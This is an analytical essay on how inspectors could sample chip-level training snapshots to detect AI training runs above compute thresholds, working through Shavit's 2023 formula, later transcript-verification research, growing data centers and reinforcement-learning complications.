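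Enrichment plants are probably a closer match to data centers than fuel ponds are. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors must find out how the operator used them, and they visit some plants at short notice to look around and take samples. The IAEA calculates the chance of detecting this kind of misuse from how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts. The equivalent for chips would be a rule that operators keep every log until after the next inspection.

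Operators sell or scrap old hardware, so chips will sometimes leave a facility between inspections. The IAEA's rule for fuel going into dry casks, which is to check it thoroughly while that is still possible, seems sensible for chips too. With a 3,215-chip run in a 100,000-chip facility, moving from the medium level to the high one means reading 72 chips instead of 22. In the pond where one assembly is enough for a bomb, it means measuring 450 assemblies instead of 250.

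## The 2023 proposal to catch a Chinchilla-sized run

A chip's log fills up over time, whereas a container of plutonium is either short of material or not, whenever inspectors measure it. Inspectors may also come back every month to read more chips. In March 2023 Shavit published a sample-size formula that allows for both the growing logs and the repeat visits. The Chinchilla in his paper's title is a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, after training it with 5.76×10²³ FLOP.

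His plan needs a complete list of who owns which chip, as well as snapshots on the chips and transcripts from the operator. He thought governments could build this list because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could then make chips at the 14-nanometer level or finer. Governments would track each chip from the factory to its buyer, and whoever last held a missing chip would be held responsible for it. He also assumes that an operator would break the rule only if it could still appear to comply, so a high risk of detection should be enough to deter it.

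### The equation, term by term

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must read in each round of inspections:

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))) × T_m/T

Most of its symbols have counterparts in the earlier examples:

| Shavit's notation | Meaning | Symbol used here |
|---|---|---|
| C | chips the operator owns | N |
| s | chips read in each round | n |
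| p | chance of catching the run | 1 − β |
| H/(aT) | chips in the run | D |
| 1 − e^(−f·T_m) | chance that a participating chip has logged a snapshot | q |

T is the length of the run in days, T_m is the time between rounds, and f is the average number of snapshots a chip logs per day. In the new symbols, the equation becomes

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − q × D/N) × T_m/T

Without q and the last factor, this is the binomial formula.

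Shavit assumes that each chip runs at its full rated speed, which for an H100 is 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP per day. At that speed, a run of 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ figure in the EU's AI Act, takes about 114,600 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. In a facility with 100,000 H100s, the share D/N is 0.314 percent. Strictly, H and T describe only the part of the run after it has crossed the threshold, because earlier snapshots are not evidence of a violation. His guarantee is therefore for runs of at least twice the threshold.

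The second term, q, accounts for chips that take part in the run but haven't logged a snapshot yet. Snapshots come at random moments at a constant average rate f, so the chance that a chip logs none in t days is e^(−f·t). Shavit sets f at 0.1, or one snapshot every ten days, and T_m at 30 days. A chip then logs three snapshots per round on average, and the chance that it logs none is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, so q is about 0.95.

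An operator would want fewer snapshots, because each one briefly freezes a chip and the other chips in the run may have to wait for it. If they do, taking one snapshot per chip every ten days would pause a run on 314 chips about 31 times a day and a run on 3,215 chips about 320 times a day. Shavit suggests using the lowest rate that still ensures the chips used in a large run hold a snapshot from it.

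The last factor, T_m/T, spreads the readings over the length of the run. A year contains about 12.2 rounds of 30 days, and inspectors need to find the run in only one of them, so they can divide the total number of readings they need by the number of rounds. In the example the total is 771, or 64 chips a month.

The 90 percent chance of detection applies to the whole year. The first round of 64 readings has only a 17 percent chance of catching the run, and the chance rises to 68 percent after six rounds. An agency that wants to stop a run before it finishes needs a larger sample. Shavit suggests planning for a fraction of H and sampling continuously.

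### Two entries from his table

Shavit tabulates the readings per year for six sizes of run, three of them real models and three projections, with p = 0.9. Two of the entries work out as follows:

| Step | GPT-3-sized run, 1,000 chips | 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP run, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Run size, H | 3.14×10²³ FLOP | 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-days, H/a | 3,634 | 114,583 |
| Chips for one year, D | 9.96 | 313.9 |
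| Share, D/N | 0.996% | 0.314% |
| Share × q | 0.946% | 0.298% |
| ln 0.1 / ln(1 − share × q) | 242.2 | 770.8 |
| Readings per year | 243 | 771 |

The GPT-3 case is almost the same as the earlier case of 10 chips among 1,000, where the exact calculation gave 205 readings in a single draw for a 90 percent chance of detection. Shavit's figure is 38 higher, partly because some chips may not have logged a snapshot and partly because inspectors who draw a new sample from all the chips every month will sometimes pick the same chip twice. But monthly sampling gives them a chance of finding the run while it is still going on.

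The whole table follows from the same calculation:

| Run | FLOP | H100s for one year | Readings, 1,000 chips | Readings, 100,000 chips | Readings, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14×10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76×10²³ | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56×10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion parameters | 9.9×10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
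| Projected, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27×10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3×10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

The empty cells are runs that need more chips than the operator has.

If the operator has 100 times as many chips, inspectors need about 100 times as many readings to find the same run. If the run is 31.5 times as large, as the 280-billion-parameter model is compared with GPT-3, they need about 31.5 times fewer. As long as the run takes up a small share of the chips, the whole table comes down to

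readings per year ≈ 2.42 N/D

The multiplier is 2.3, from the earlier shortcut for 90 percent detection, divided by a q of 0.95. Catching a GPT-3-sized run always takes as many readings as about 24 percent of the stock. Catching the 9.9×10²⁴ run takes as many as 0.77 percent of the stock.

The table is therefore encouraging only for large runs. At Shavit's rate, one inspector could do 771 readings in a year. Catching a Chinchilla-sized run in the same facility would mean finding 19 chips, which would take more than 13 inspectors.

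### How much the assumptions matter

For the 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP run among 100,000 chips, changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Readings per year |
|---|---|
| None | 771 |
| Chips run at 40% of rated speed | 308 |
| Chips are three times as fast | 2,315 |
| 95% chance of detection | 1,003 |
| 99% chance of detection | 1,542 |
| One snapshot a day | 733 |
| One snapshot every 100 days | 2,829 |

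At 40 percent of rated speed, the run needs 2.5 times as many chips, or 785, and inspectors need only 308 readings. If they read 771 chips anyway, they would catch the run 99.7 percent of the time. Shavit's assumption of full speed therefore provides a generous safety margin, but that margin can disappear if the operator trains in 8-bit arithmetic. His figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, and an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. An operator who trained in 8-bit and ran the chips at more than half their peak 8-bit speed would need fewer than 314 of them.

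Raising the chance of detection from 90 to 95 percent multiplies the number of readings by 1.3, whatever the size of the run or the facility. For a 95 percent chance at the 40 percent utilization used in the earlier examples, inspectors need a sample of 401 accelerators. That is about half of Shavit's figure, so his margin for utilization more than covers the stricter standard.

The snapshot rate greatly affects the number of readings only if it is too low. Ten times as many snapshots would save inspectors 38 readings a year but make the operator's chips freeze ten times as often. With a tenth as many snapshots, only a quarter of the participating chips would hold one after a month, and the number of readings would nearly quadruple.

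Even that overstates the effect, because Equation 1 applies the first month's q to every round. A chip keeps its old snapshots, so by the second month of a run the chance that it holds at least one has risen from 95 percent to 99.75 percent. Shavit knows this and ignores it to stay on the safe side. With monthly rounds the simplification makes little difference, since counting the growing logs would lower the total only from 771 to about 736. With weekly rounds the equation gives 1,456 readings a year, almost twice the 746 or so that an agency would need.

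The run's length, T, matters much less when inspectors return repeatedly than when they inspect only once. Shavit finds that under repeated inspections, an operator gains very little by stretching a run over more time.

The derivation in his Appendix B contains two slips. One line gives the chance of catching the run over all rounds as (1 − p_n)^⌈T/T_m⌉, where p_n is the chance of missing it in one round and the exponent is the number of rounds. This is the chance of catching the run in *every* round, which at 64 readings a month would be less than one in a billion. The formula should be 1 − p_n^⌈T/T_m⌉, and the next line of the derivation correctly applies the exponent to p_n alone. He then concludes that inspectors need to read "no more than" s chips, but they need to read at least s, as in Equation 1.

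Neither slip affects the table, but its caption is a little confusing because it gives T as 30 days. The printed numbers fit a run of 365 days with rounds every 30 days. With T = 30, the two worked entries would come to about 229 and 758 readings a year.

### A snapshot needs a transcript

All these numbers are based on the assumption that one snapshot is enough to expose the run, which is true only if the inspector can match the snapshot to a training transcript.

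To test the match, the inspector needs the piece of the model behind the logged hash, which the operator hands over with the transcript. The inspector then takes a checkpoint (a saved version of the whole model) from shortly before the snapshot, repeats the training from there with the data in the transcript, and checks whether the result contains a piece close to the one the operator supplied. The two pieces will not be identical even if the operator is honest, because tiny differences in how chips round numbers make repeated runs diverge.

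Operators would not want inspectors to see their data and models, so Shavit proposes a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The operator loads the transcript, the cluster runs the tests, and the inspector learns only whether the transcript passed.

The operator has to keep transcripts for small permitted runs too, because their snapshots look the same as those from a forbidden run. A large model's checkpoints may take up terabytes each, and the operator has to store them until the inspection.

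A dishonest operator might claim that the snapshot shows the random numbers a model starts from, before any training. It might also try to get around a compute threshold by reporting one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended, since every short run could be under the limit. To prevent both, Shavit would require every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator and a short seed, which inspectors can check afterward.

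He also suggests that operators commit to their data and settings before training begins, by having the chip log a hash of them. The snapshots don't exist at that point, so operators can't tailor a false transcript to them. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

A larger sample does not make up for a weak transcript test. Suppose an operator has a false transcript that accounts for every snapshot from the run and has a 10 percent chance of passing. With 771 readings, the chance of detection falls from 90 to 81 percent. Reading all 100,000 chips would raise it only to 90 percent. Extra snapshots make forgery harder, because each one records another piece of the model at another moment. Equation 1 omits this effect because nobody knows how large it is.

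### Work on transcripts since 2023

The idea of repeating only parts of a training run predates Shavit's proposal. Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to let developers prove that a model is theirs. A thief doesn't know the model's history and has no reason to spend more on a forgery than the training cost. But the operator of a forbidden run knows the history and might willingly pay double the cost of training to hide it.

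The first follow-up, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), came four months after the proposal. It uses the fact that a model does unusually well for a while on text it has just seen. A genuine checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the operator says came immediately before it, while a checkpoint that the operator faked by averaging two others does not. The test needs only a small part of the data, and with a 1 percent sample the new checks take 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training.

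They also derive the model's starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would scramble the order, which should make it impractical to work backward from a finished model to a false dataset.

Choi and colleagues tried several forgeries on a small GPT-2 model. In one, they joined the end of one training run to the beginning of another, which would let an operator hide most of a model's training. The jump between the two runs stood out, and the model showed no sign of having memorized the earlier data it had supposedly been trained on. In another, they secretly trained on additional data. The memorization test could not detect this, because an inspector can't test for data he doesn't know about, but repeating the affected part of the training revealed it.

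Choosing which segments to repeat is the same sampling problem as choosing which chips to read. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If the operator falsified half of them, inspectors who repeated four at random would catch it 96 percent of the time. If the operator falsified only one, inspectors would have to repeat all 18 to be at least 95 percent sure of catching it. An operator disguising a run of twice the legal limit has to hide half of the work, so the first case is more relevant to a compute threshold. Packing all the hidden work into a single segment would also produce a large change in the weights, which inspectors could look for.

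These results come from very small models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the GPT-2 run took about 6.6×10¹⁸ FLOP. The run in Shavit's table that takes 771 readings uses 1.5 million times as much. Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and do not claim that they are provably secure. The fixed data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data depends on what the model does during training. This limitation matters more now that developers rely on reinforcement learning for their strongest models.

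Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for faked training records among open research problems. Scher and Thiergart rated snapshots on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. They thought snapshots were probably worth trying on existing chips, even if those chips are not very secure.

More recent systems collect evidence during training instead of reconstructing it later. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program on the developer's machines keeps a signed record of every update to the model and immediately repeats a random 1 percent of them. If each update independently has a 1 percent chance of being repeated, an operator who falsifies 299 updates has a 95 percent chance of being caught, and a large run has many thousands of updates. In their experiments, the method detected secretly added data much more reliably than the statistical tests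 from 2023.

Liu and Sharma tested models with up to 2 billion parameters, on which the system slowed training by at most 19 percent. That may be too much for a treaty, since Shavit expected operators to accept a 1 percent overhead far more readily than a 20 percent one. The fast version also relies on the assumption that the developer cannot alter or imitate a scrambled program running on its own computers. This seems reasonable for the system's original purpose, which was to make research papers more trustworthy, but it would be unlikely to hold against a government.

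*SciCheck* (2026), another system for checking scientific work, reduces the storage problem. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer publishes a hash of the checkpoints. A random number generated only then is used to choose which segments someone else will repeat, and the developer can delete the checkpoints for the rest. An operator under a treaty could do the same instead of keeping every checkpoint until the inspectors arrive.

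Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents, would remove the need for a trusted cluster. Shavit ruled them out as too slow for training large models, and Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that they would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the developer's overhead at 2 to 10 percent in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. In their design, the developer commits to hashes of intermediate results during training and later provides proofs only for randomly chosen steps.

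That estimate is for a system nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey, describes fine-tuning as the natural starting point, with the developer training a small add-on and leaving the large model unchanged. That task is very different from a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

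Other researchers propose methods that don't use snapshots on chips. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes devices that record the traffic between chips. Inspectors would check random samples of the records in sealed rooms. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, looks for a property that ordinary use of a model has and frontier training lacks, so that developers would not have to reveal anything confidential. If inspectors sampled traffic records instead of chips, the binomial formula would still apply, but N and D would be numbers of records. A year-long run would leave traces in far more than 314 records.

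## A run at a fixed compute threshold in ever larger facilities

The 100,000-chip facility in the earlier examples is no longer especially large. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, as the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. The record has since doubled about every seven months. By late November 2026 it was held by the same company's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. A compute threshold written into law doesn't rise with the size of data centers, so a run at the threshold takes up a shrinking share of the largest ones.

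### The same run in a larger building

Take the 10²⁵ FLOP run from the first example, which needs 3,215 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. For a 95 percent chance of catching it, inspectors need these samples:

| Chips in the facility | Share in the run | Readings | Fraction of chips read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | 8 | 0.080% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 92 | 0.092% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 930 | 0.093% |
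| 5,104,000 | 0.063% | 4,753 | 0.093% |

The last row gives the projected size, in H100-equivalents, of a site now under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that the site will be this size once it is running in late 2028.

From 100,000 chips upward, the number of readings grows almost in proportion to the facility's size, so the fraction read hardly changes. The 3N/D shortcut gives a fraction of 3/D, or 0.093 percent for a run on 3,215 chips, regardless of facility size. The shortcut is accurate only when the run uses a small share of the facility's chips. In the 10,000-chip facility, where the run uses about a third of them, the shortcut gives 10 readings, but 8 are enough.

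Suppose negotiators in 2024 had written a treaty requiring 92 readings per facility, based on the largest site at the time. Those 92 readings would catch the run only 26 percent of the time in a facility with a million H100s, and about 18 percent of the time at Colossus 2.

The number of readings grows with the total stock of chips, however operators divide it among buildings. If the same million chips stood in ten facilities of 100,000 and inspectors didn't know which one hosted the run, they would need 92 readings at each, or 920 in total.

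A list of chips also goes out of date quickly at this pace. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated that Colossus 2 could supply its computing hardware with about 946 megawatts. By late November, the estimate was 1,246 megawatts. If the number of chips rose in proportion, a sample planned at the start of the month for a 95 percent chance of detection would have had about a 90 percent chance by the end.

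### Moving the threshold

Now keep the facility at a million H100s and change H instead:

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Chips for 90 days | Readings for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | for comparison | 321,502 | 8 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York laws | 32,150 | 92 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 3,215 | 930 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft agreement, ban | 322 | 9,259 |
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft agreement, monitoring | 4 | about 527,000 |

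Dividing the threshold by ten has nearly the same effect as multiplying the facility by ten. Putting the formula for D into the 3N/D shortcut shows why:

n ≈ 3 × (N × a × T) / H

The product in brackets is the most computing the facility could do during the run. For a million H100s over 90 days, it is 3.11×10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 311 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors need about three times as many readings as the number of runs of that size the facility could complete in that time.

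The EU and US thresholds trigger duties but ban nothing, so an inspector enforcing them would be looking for a run that the developer had failed to declare. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's training data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now thinks that is too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that the higher threshold can miss capable models, and says that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. In a million-chip facility, Anthropic's proposal would raise the sample from 92 chips to 930.

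The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They chose low numbers because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. When they wrote, several models near the frontier were only slightly over the proposed limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. To find a run of that size among a million H100s, inspectors would need about 2,300 readings.

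Random sampling can still catch a run at the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, with roughly nine inspectors per million chips. It isn't practical for the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, because four H100s can do that much in 90 days, and inspectors would have to read more than half the facility's chips to find them. The draft agreement doesn't depend on sampling for this, because it gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first. It also bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²². Somebody with a cluster small enough to be allowed outside monitored facilities could therefore do training that the agreement is meant to monitor.

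The figures in the table assume a 90-day run, but inspectors may find a longer run plausible. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall 2026) puts the longest run worth starting at 1/g years, where g is the sum of the yearly logarithmic growth rates for hardware, algorithms and budgets. If all three keep improving, a developer who starts a longer run will be overtaken by one who waits and trains with better tools. Under an agreement like MIRI's, which would slow progress, the limit is about 740 days. A 10²⁵ FLOP run of that length would need only 392 H100s, and a single inspection of a million chips would take about 7,600 readings.

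At today's faster rates of progress, with hardware getting 1.37 times better value and algorithms three times as efficient each year, the limit on a run's length is at most 258 days. A run that long would need 1,122 chips, and inspectors would need 2,665 readings to catch it. An agreement that slows AI progress raises the limit and so makes long runs on fewer chips more attractive. The limit is based on what makes economic sense, so an operator with few chips and no better option might train for longer.

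### How much of a real site a frontier run fills

These are the five largest sites in late November 2026 by Epoch AI's estimates. The readings are for a 95 percent chance of detection, worked out as if every chip were an H100:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Share taken by a 10²⁶ run | Readings, 10²⁶ run | Readings, 10²⁵ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 2.2% | 136 | 1,373 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 3.2% | 94 | 948 |
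| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 3.9% | 75 | 761 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 4.2% | 71 | 716 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 4.2% | 71 | 715 |

New Carlisle is the best facility to work through, because Anthropic uses it and has just published information about the size of its training runs. Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP set new records for capability.

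At 40 percent utilization, all of New Carlisle could do 2.83×10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough in principle to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three and a half days and a 10²⁵ FLOP run in eight and a half hours. Nobody trains like that, because each training step has to wait for the one before. Spread over 90 days, the 10²⁶ run would occupy 32,150 H100-equivalents, or 3.9 percent of the site. It would occupy half the site only if Anthropic finished it in about a week.

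So a run the size of most 2026 Claude models no longer fills a large share of a leading facility, which is a recent change. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch's estimates of training compute, gives 10^26.5 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3. Under the assumptions used here, that requires 101,700 H100s for 90 days, slightly more than all of Colossus 1 in September 2024. An inspector there could have read almost any chip and found the run. In Colossus 2, the same run would take up 7 percent of the facility.

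The very largest runs may still fill most of a building. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that pretraining Anthropic's next frontier model will take about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. That would occupy 59 percent of New Carlisle for 90 days, and four random readings would probably catch it. Nesov also suggests that the Claude models above 10²⁶ FLOP this year were the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable. A run at the level where the EU's rules begin takes up only 0.4 percent of New Carlisle, so inspectors would need many more readings to catch it.

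### What faster chips do

The figure of 818,000 for New Carlisle is in H100-equivalents, but Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, so the inspectors' list there would have a different number of entries. This hardly matters as long as the chips are all alike, because the sample size depends on the share D/N, which stays the same when both numbers are converted into physical chips.

Inspectors who know only how many chips a facility has could badly misjudge the sample they need. Parshall counts a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips as about 18 H100-equivalents, or 2.25 per chip. If an operator replaces a million H100s with a million B200s, the 10²⁵ run needs 1,429 chips instead of 3,215, and the sample rises from 930 to 2,093. If the operator instead buys only enough B200s to match the old computing power, about 444,000, the sample stays at 930.

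Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI was heading for 1.44 million chips in operation. To find a 10²⁵ run anywhere among them, inspectors would need 1,340 readings if the chips were all H100s and 3,015 if they were all B200s. A registry should therefore record the model of each chip as well as the number of chips, because inspectors couldn't tell from the number alone how many readings they need.

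Even H100-equivalents can understate how fast a facility can train, because they usually refer to 16-bit arithmetic. As in the case from Shavit's table, an operator can train in 8-bit at about twice the speed. According to Nesov, the speedup is 4.4-fold on Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation. In a facility with Rubin chips worth a million H100s, an operator who got the full speedup would need chips worth only 731 H100s for the 10²⁵ run. The sample would grow to about 4,100 chips. A treaty could avoid this by giving 8-bit operations less weight than 16-bit ones when it counts FLOP. Otherwise inspectors have to plan for the fastest arithmetic on the chips that is good enough for training.

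### Which chips took part in reinforcement learning

So far we have assumed that every participating chip does the same job, which is roughly true of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers can split this work between two groups of chips. One group runs the current model to generate attempts. The other uses the scored attempts to update the weights, then sends the new weights to the first group.

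Reinforcement learning (RL) has become too important to leave out of the count of training compute. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The 10²⁶ figure for the 2026 Claude models includes RL, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification by McCandlish.

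Whether the generating chips "took part" in the run is really two separate questions. A rule has to say whether their operations count toward the threshold. Inspectors have to know whether reading one of them would reveal the run. Suppose that the run consists entirely of RL, that three quarters of the chips generate text, and that all chips sustain the same speed. In a million-chip facility with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the answers change the sample like this:

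| | Any chip in the run reveals it | Only chips that update weights reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **All operations count toward the threshold** | 3,215 chips, 930 readings | 804 chips, 3,718 readings |
| **Only weight updates count** | 12,860 chips, 232 readings | 3,215 chips, 930 readings |

The top right cell is the most worrying for inspectors. The run is as large as before, but three quarters of its chips are generating text and don't appear to be training, so the sample has to be four times as large. If nine tenths of the chips generated text, inspectors would need 9,259 readings, as many as for a threshold one tenth as high.

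The bottom row looks better for inspectors only because its rule is weaker. If generation doesn't count, an operator can do 4×10²⁵ FLOP before crossing the threshold, and could also move as much of the work as possible into generation. It is probably best to count all operations and make sure that inspectors can recognize a chip that is generating.

Shavit's snapshots may let inspectors distinguish chips that generate training data from chips that serve a finished model to customers. A generating chip holds part of the model, and that part changes whenever the chips that update the model send a new version. With one snapshot every ten days, a generating chip would log about nine over a 90-day run, each with different weights. A chip serving customers would mostly log the same weights. Inspectors could treat constantly changing weights as a reason to ask for a transcript, although a company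 that often updates its products would sometimes show a similar pattern.

An inspection that only sorts chips into "training" and "inference" would do worse. Monitoring under the MIRI draft starts with this distinction. Generating text for RL uses the same computations as answering a customer, so the inspection could pass chips used for RL as harmless.

Two factors can make the run easier to catch. First, chips usually sustain fewer operations per second when they generate text than when they update weights, so a run with a given number of FLOP needs more chips. If the generating chips in the example managed only 10 percent of peak speed while the updating chips stayed at 40 percent, the run would occupy 7,349 chips, of which 1,837 would update weights. Inspectors would need 407 readings if every chip revealed the run and 1,628 if only the updating chips did. Second, if the operator pretrained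 the model on the same chips earlier in the run, all of them would hold snapshots from that stage. Whether inspectors can count only the updating chips matters most when an operator puts an existing model through a long course of RL.

### How heavy the workload is

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year, one inspector could do 930 readings in a little over eleven months. That is a very small force for a million H100s, which would cost roughly $31 billion at Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure of about $500,000 for sixteen. Even a 99 percent chance of detection would take only 1,430 readings. On this view, the growth of data centers is a minor problem that a few more inspectors can solve.

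Governments care about what a model can do, and their compute thresholds use FLOP as a stand-in for that. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

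If the threshold stays fixed, better algorithms don't change the sample size, but they let an operator train a stronger model without crossing the threshold. If the threshold is lowered to keep covering the same level of capability, inspectors have to read more accelerators. At the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Parshall uses for today's conditions, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3×10²⁴ after one year and 1.1×10²⁴ after two. In a facility that stayed at a million H100s, the sample would grow from 930 to about 2,800 and then 8,300.

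The facilities are growing as well. By the end of 2028 the largest site may be Stargate New Mexico, with 5.1 million H100-equivalents. Finding a run at the lowered threshold there would take about 42,500 readings, compared with 1,373 for a 10²⁵ run at Colossus 2 today. One inspector could no longer do this, and the site would need 43, which is still a conceivable number. The projected size assumes that growth slows, because 5.1 million is only about 3.5 times the current record, while doubling every seven months would give nearly 11 times the record in two years.

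An agreement could act on these causes directly. MIRI's draft restricts both training and research on better algorithms. Parshall cites an assumption that efficiency would then grow by 50 percent a year, and the sample for a million chips would reach about 2,100 after two years instead of 8,300. But someone would also have to verify the restrictions on research, and reading randomly chosen chips would help little with that.

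backslashN calls the December news really bad for most agreements that depend on verifying compute, and wonders whether unmonitored compute could soon be enough for dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that reproducing Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest released models, would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with this year's better methods. In a million-chip facility, inspectors would catch a run of that size with 92 readings. Another threefold gain in efficiency would raise the number to about 280, which is still easy. Undeclared chips look like the bigger danger, since even a larger sample from the list of declared chips wouldn't include them.

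Some of the newest proposals would drop FLOP as the main measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect the gains from RL, and would add tests of the finished model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index, 137 against 149. Either kind of limit may track danger better than a count of operations, but neither gives inspectors a value for D. They would have to estimate the fewest chips on which a developer could reach the forbidden loss or score, and a developer with an unpublished improvement could reach it on fewer.

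## A run that has only just crossed the threshold

A training run breaks a compute limit only when it passes H, so a snapshot from before that moment shows a model that the operator was allowed to train. If inspectors find such a snapshot, the operator can hand over an honest transcript up to that point and say that training stopped there. The sample sizes for the million-chip facility were calculated as if every snapshot from the run were evidence of a violation, but very few are if the run ends just past the limit.

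This is why Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, which include another H FLOP of training beyond the limit. If H is 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 2H on 3,215 chips takes 180 days. The last 90 days are incriminating, so the 930 readings from the earlier example are still enough.

### How much evidence the last days leave

Suppose the run continues for t days after passing H. At Shavit's rate of f snapshots a day, a chip logs none in that time with probability e^(−f·t), so a participating chip holds at least one incriminating snapshot with probability

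q = 1 − e^(−f·t)

and inspectors need

n = ln β / ln(1 − q × D/N)

readings. Take 3,215 chips among a million, working for 90 days, with one snapshot per chip every ten days (f = 0.1). The table keeps this run fixed and varies the point at which it passes the limit:

| Run passes the limit | Final size | Days past the limit | q | Readings for 95% | Chance of detection with 930 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
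| Halfway | 2H | 45 | 0.99 | 941 | 95% |
| After 91% of the run | 1.1H | 8.2 | 0.56 | 1,667 | 81% |
| After 99% of the run | 1.01H | 0.9 | 0.085 | 10,929 | 23% |

A run that exceeds the threshold by 10 percent still takes a manageable number of readings to catch, but one that exceeds it by 1 percent takes nearly twelve times as many as a run of 2H.

When t is only a day or two, q is close to f × t. The number of chips with evidence is then about f times the chip-days of work beyond the limit, so halving the overshoot roughly doubles the number of chips inspectors must read. If the overshoot is small enough, even reading every chip can miss the run. A run that stops 13 minutes after passing the limit has done 30 chip-days of forbidden work. Its chips have logged three incriminating snapshots on average, and the chance that they have logged none is 5 percent.

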